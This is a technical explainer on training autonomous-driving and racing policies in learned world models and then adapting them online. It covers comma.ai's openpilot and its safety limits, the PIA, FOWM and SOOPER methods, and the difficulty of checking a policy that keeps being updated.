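The simulator is a world model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video. It receives two seconds of past images and the simulated car's movements, and generates up to seven seconds of new images. It also receives images from later in the recorded drive, so it can suggest actions that lead there. A much smaller network, the policy, drives in the generated video and learns to predict the suggested actions. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The policy learns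 by imitation inside a model, with no reward to maximise, so the method is only a comparison for reinforcement learning.

The approach still depends on the model's accuracy. In comma.ai's earlier, hand-coded simulator, policies learned to exploit flaws in the images. For instance, if the image looks distorted whenever the simulated car is off course, a policy can learn to steer by the distortion, which is absent on a real road. The company expects that a policy smaller than the simulator won't exploit such flaws, but offers no proof. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives reason to doubt this, although its theorem concerns policies that maximise a reward. As a precaution, comma.ai also adds random delays and errors to steering, braking and other quantities during training.

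Separate code limits what the policy can make the car do. According to comma.ai's documentation page *Safety*, the driver must always be able to take over by pressing the brake or the cancel button, and the system must not change the car's path too quickly for the driver to react. At the maximum permitted steering command, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move 1 metre sideways. The code for taking over runs on a separate real-time unit, as comma.ai explains in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*.

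These limits use no model of the surroundings, so they cannot detect that the car should be braking. A policy that holds a constant speed towards a stopped vehicle breaks neither limit, and only the driver can prevent the crash. In September 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into openpilot after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured eleven (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

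The crash count alone is not evidence against the learned policy. In *openpilot 0.10*, learned speed control was available only in "Experimental" mode, and version 0.11 still offered adaptive cruise control as an alternative. Investigators would need to know the version and mode in each crash to tell which part failed. comma.ai's evidence that the new policy is better includes users choosing Experimental mode more often, which measures preference, not safety.

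### Prior-Informed Adaptation

Remonda, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing*, continue training a world model on a full-size race car. Their method, Prior-Informed Adaptation (PIA), also plans on the car at every step, as MPC does, rather than only evaluating a fixed policy. PIA is therefore only partly an example of offline training and online application.

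The world model compresses the car's recent measurements into an internal state. It predicts how that state will change, the reward at each step of a plan, and the total reward after the plan ends. Several networks estimate the future reward, and their standard deviation u serves as the measure of uncertainty. The planner gives a plan of H steps the score

Σ γʰ (rₕ − λuₕ) + γᴴ (Q − λu_H),  h = 0, …, H − 1,

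where r is the predicted reward, Q the networks' average estimate of the reward after the plan, and λ the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1 and two plans differ only in their last term. One promises a future reward of 100 with an uncertainty of 10, and the other 95 with an uncertainty of 1. With no discounting, the planner prefers the second by 94 to 90. MOPO applies a similar penalty to the reward in training. PIA applies it while the car is driving, so the caution can shrink as soon as new data brings the networks into agreement. An error that all the networks share still goes unpenalised.

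Before the car drives, the model trains on data from the racing game Assetto Corsa, which has detailed physics, and from a simulator that drives a simple bicycle model on a map of the target track. Each transition has a label for its source and track, so the network can learn that the same command has different effects in the game and on the real car.

During adaptation, each training batch mixes old and new data. The share of old data falls in equal steps from 100 to 50 per cent, which would be about 6 percentage points after each episode in a session of eight. The old data amounts to about 65 hours, so a few minutes of new driving would have almost no influence if the algorithm drew from all the data equally.

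#### Low grip in simulation

Remonda and colleagues first tested PIA in Assetto Corsa, on tracks whose detailed simulation data they had withheld from pretraining. The table shows the results for the Silverstone track. A failure means the car left the track or stalled. FOWM, an earlier method, also adapts an offline-trained world model, but its network and training objective differ from PIA's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulated data.

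| Grip | PIA, best lap | PIA, distance per failure | FOWM, best lap | FOWM, distance per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 112.2 s | 111 km | 118.9 s | 52 km |
| Varying | 112.8 s | 75 km | 122.8 s | 31 km |
| Low | 117.6 s | 41 km | 125.9 s | 27 km |

PIA adapted better than FOWM on every surface, but at low grip it still failed 2.7 times as often per kilometre as at optimal grip. The bicycle-model data helped even though it assumed normal grip. Without this data, PIA covered 27 kilometres per failure on the low-grip surface, no better than FOWM.

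Across the five test settings, PIA averaged 453 kilometres per failure. Seven-eighths of that average comes from the Indianapolis oval, which is much easier. On the Red Bull Ring, FOWM went slightly further between failures than PIA, 63 kilometres against 55.

In a separate comparison on Silverstone, removing the uncertainty penalty cut the distance per failure from 61 to 13 kilometres and raised the number of failures from 9 to 20. The best lap was also more than a second slower without the penalty, so the penalty reduced failures here without making the car slower.

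Remonda and colleagues also tested what the bicycle model contributes. They hid either the track layout or the car's motion in its data:

| Bicycle-model data used in pretraining | Failures | Distance per failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 56 km |
| Motion only | 27 | 28 km |
| Track layout only | 14 | 80 km |
| Both | 11 | 111 km |

The crude motion data worsened performance when used alone and helped only when combined with the layout. Randomising its grip, mass and other parameters added little further improvement. With detailed data from one other track, randomisation raised the distance driven per failure from 18 to 21 kilometres but did not change the best lap.

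#### On the race car

The real tests took place on an oval track. The first 11 minutes of real data came from planned manoeuvres, such as full acceleration and driving in circles at different speeds. In each of four sessions, the car started with a model trained on the simulated data and all the real data collected by then, and training continued during the session. A lap-section time was valid only if the car finished and never went 1 metre or more outside the track.

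| Real data before the session | Successful episodes | Best valid time | Furthest outside the track, average per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 min | 3 of 8 | none | 1.53 m |
| 18 min | 5 of 8 | 51.43 s | 0.30 m |
| 39 min | 6 of 8 | 50.18 s | 0.26 m |
| 44 min | 8 of 8 | 49.55 s | 0.32 m |
| MPC, for comparison | all | 52.47 s | 0.87 m |

With 44 minutes of real data, PIA was faster than the MPC controller and stayed closer to the track limits. But an episode could count as a success even if the car violated those limits. In the first session, three episodes counted as successes although none produced a valid time. In the last session, the car's largest excursion still averaged 32 centimetres. Many of these episodes would have failed under a state constraint that forbids leaving the track at all.

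Eight episodes per session is also a very small sample. If the chance of success had been the same in the first and last sessions, their eleven successes would have split 3 to 8 only about 1.3 per cent of the time, so the improvement over the whole study is unlikely to be luck. The step from 6 of 8 to 8 of 8 could easily be luck, since the same calculation gives 23 per cent. Eight successes in eight episodes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That bound assumes a fixed policy, but this one was still training between episodes.

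Remonda and colleagues also tried PIA with real data only. The car drove erratically, and they ended the run for safety. This supports the use of simulated data, though it was a single test. They report no run on the car with simulated data alone, so the value of the first 11 minutes is unknown.

All the sessions took place on one track, with one surface and no other cars. Remonda and colleagues acknowledge that early deployments can fail when there is too little real data, and that the car can still exceed its safety limits during adaptation. The low-grip results come only from the game, so the real-car study does not show how well PIA would work in rain.

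### When further training makes a policy worse

Continuing to train a good policy can ruin it. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a remote-controlled race car. The runs used a model-free algorithm, but its critic causes a problem that can also occur in model-based methods with a critic.

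A critic trained in simulation predicts future rewards accurately for the simulator but not for the real robot. It overestimates the value of some actions, and the next update makes the policy choose them more often. The robot then reaches states where the critic is even less accurate, so the following update can be worse still. This is what As and colleagues call a "downward spiral".

They analyse it by comparing how fast the critic and the policy change. Suppose the critic's error is e and each critic update multiplies it by q, which is less than 1. If the policy changes only once for every M critic updates, then

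error in the policy update ≤ β × C × qᴹ × e,

where β is the policy's learning rate and C measures how strongly the critic's error affects the update. With q = 0.9, one critic update leaves 90 per cent of the error and 20 leave 12 per cent. The analysis assumes that the critic is already close to the values it would settle on, so it explains the remedy but doesn't guarantee that training will be stable.

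As and colleagues tested three precautions:

- Keep old data in the training batches. New data starts at half of each batch and gradually replaces the old. Reusing real data from earlier runs made learning faster on all three robots.
- If the simulated data is no longer available, drive with the unchanged policy for a while before updating anything. The race car did this for five episodes of 250 steps, about 20 seconds of driving in total. Without this step, the performance of the car and the four-legged robot dropped noticeably, while the arm learned well anyway.
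- Update the policy once for every 20 critic updates and at a lower learning rate. When the team updated both networks equally often and at the same rate, training became unstable and failed to improve any of the three robots.

The race car had to park at a given point as quickly as possible. The policy trained in simulation often overshot the point on the real car, but after further training it parked faster and more precisely. These results concern reward; the study imposed no safety constraint, and people still reset the robots and kept them safe.

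PIA also retains old data, but its share never falls below half. Keeping simulated data permanently is less of a problem in PIA because the network receives labels that identify which transitions came from the real car.

Safety constraints make further training harder. In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) write that directly fine-tuning an offline-trained safe policy usually reduces its performance and safety. They keep the old policy alongside a new one and choose between the two proposed actions with probabilities that depend on each action's estimated value. They tested the method in the real world on a robot arm, not a vehicle.

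### Exploring from a policy that is already safe

SOOPER, a method from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), starts from a cautious policy, called the prior, that engineers trained offline or in a simulator. A second policy explores, and the prior takes over if the exploration might use up a safety budget.

The budget d limits the expected cost of a whole run. At each step, the exploring policy proposes an action a in state s. The car applies it only if

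cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d,

where Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the car takes this action and follows the prior from then on. Otherwise, the car uses the prior.

Suppose the budget is 10 and there is no discounting. The car has used 3 when the exploring policy proposes driving close to an obstacle. If Q is 5, the total is 8 and the car may go ahead, but if Q is 8, the total is 11 and the prior takes over. When the prior takes over later in a run, the previous check has already ensured that following it from there should keep the total within the budget. If the first proposal fails the check, the prior drives from the start, which is safe by assumption. This resembles a safety filter with a backup plan, except that it limits the expected total and does not protect every individual state.

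Wendl and colleagues make Q pessimistic by adding a penalty to the cost wherever the learned dynamics model is uncertain. As the car collects data, the uncertainty shrinks, so the exploring policy may try more.

The exploring policy trains in the learned model, where a run ends as soon as the prior would take over. The policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior would have earned, so it gains from avoiding the takeover only if it can do better than the prior. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect useful data.

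#### What SOOPER guarantees

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. They also bound the cumulative regret, which is the total reward lost compared with the best permitted policy. The bound grows as the square root of the number of episodes, multiplied by a term for how hard the dynamics are to learn. If that term grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode approaches zero.

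The safety proof requires several things of the real vehicle:

- The prior must satisfy the cost limit under every dynamics model that is considered possible at the start.
- The true dynamics must be among those models and remain within the uncertainty range as the model learns.
- The dynamics must be smooth, with known limits on how quickly they change and how complex they are.
- Random disturbances must be independent from one step to the next and follow a normal distribution. (Wendl and colleagues say that this can be relaxed somewhat.)

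If every initial model assumes a dry road, the first two assumptions fail on a slippery one, and the prior may also brake too late. A sudden change from asphalt to ice breaks the smoothness assumption too, unless the state includes the grip. In practice, an ensemble of neural networks estimates the uncertainty, with no proof that the true dynamics lie within its estimated range.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the expected accumulated cost, so individual runs can exceed the budget. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on particular states for future work.

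#### Tests

In five simulated tasks where the dynamics changed after initial training, SOOPER stayed within its safety limits throughout. Its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every other method that did so. It also stayed within the limit when its prior was trained only on recorded data, using a version of MOPO.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Training started from a prior learned in a physics simulator, and by the end the car earned roughly twice the prior's reward. The measured cost, averaged over five runs with different random seeds, stayed within the limit at every stage. This is good evidence that the method can work outside simulation, but an average can hide a run that exceeds the limit, and hitting a tyre with a model car has no serious consequences.

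### Checking a policy that keeps changing

Each update to a policy restarts the count of failure-free test runs. If engineers need about 3,000 runs to bound the failure rate at one in a thousand, a policy that changes after each of eight episodes needs 24,000 in total. A simulator may provide that many, but the updates are meant to correct errors in the simulator. A policy that has adapted to the real car could fail in the old simulation and drive well on the road, or the reverse. Engineers can update the simulator too, but new data improves it mainly in conditions the car has driven in.

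Further training can even remove caution that the policy will need later. Suppose domain randomisation has taught the braking policy to start braking 40 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s, so that it can stop on a slippery road. The car then trains on dry roads all summer. It can stop within 20 metres on these roads, and braking later saves time, so training moves the braking point to 20 metres from the obstacle. The model becomes more accurate for dry roads, and the policy earns more reward. On the first slippery road of autumn, the car brakes too late and hits the obstacle at 14 m/s. Keeping data from slippery roads in the training batches reduces this risk, but a schedule that gradually drops all the old data removes that protection.

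Engineers can avoid repeated testing by placing the guarantee in a part that stays fixed, such as a valid safety filter. SOOPER does this only partly, because its prior stays fixed but the model and the cost estimate that determine when to use it change after every episode. Engineers can therefore rely on the guarantee only if they are confident that the uncertainty estimates remain valid through all the updates.

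Simple limits on commands are much easier to recheck. The limits in openpilot are comparisons with fixed thresholds, so comma.ai mainly needs to test values near each threshold. The company also deliberately adds errors to the safety code to see whether the tests catch them, which now takes 30 seconds according to the notes for *openpilot 0.11*. But the limits guarantee much less than a filter that accounts for stopping distance.

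Engineers can also collect data on the road, train elsewhere and release a new fixed policy only after testing it. comma.ai tests its software in isolation, on the device and in vehicles before each release. Every car runs a known version between releases, which keeps the main advantage of offline training. Periodic updates can correct for slow changes, such as a new type of tyre becoming common, but they come too late to help a car that unexpectedly drives onto ice.
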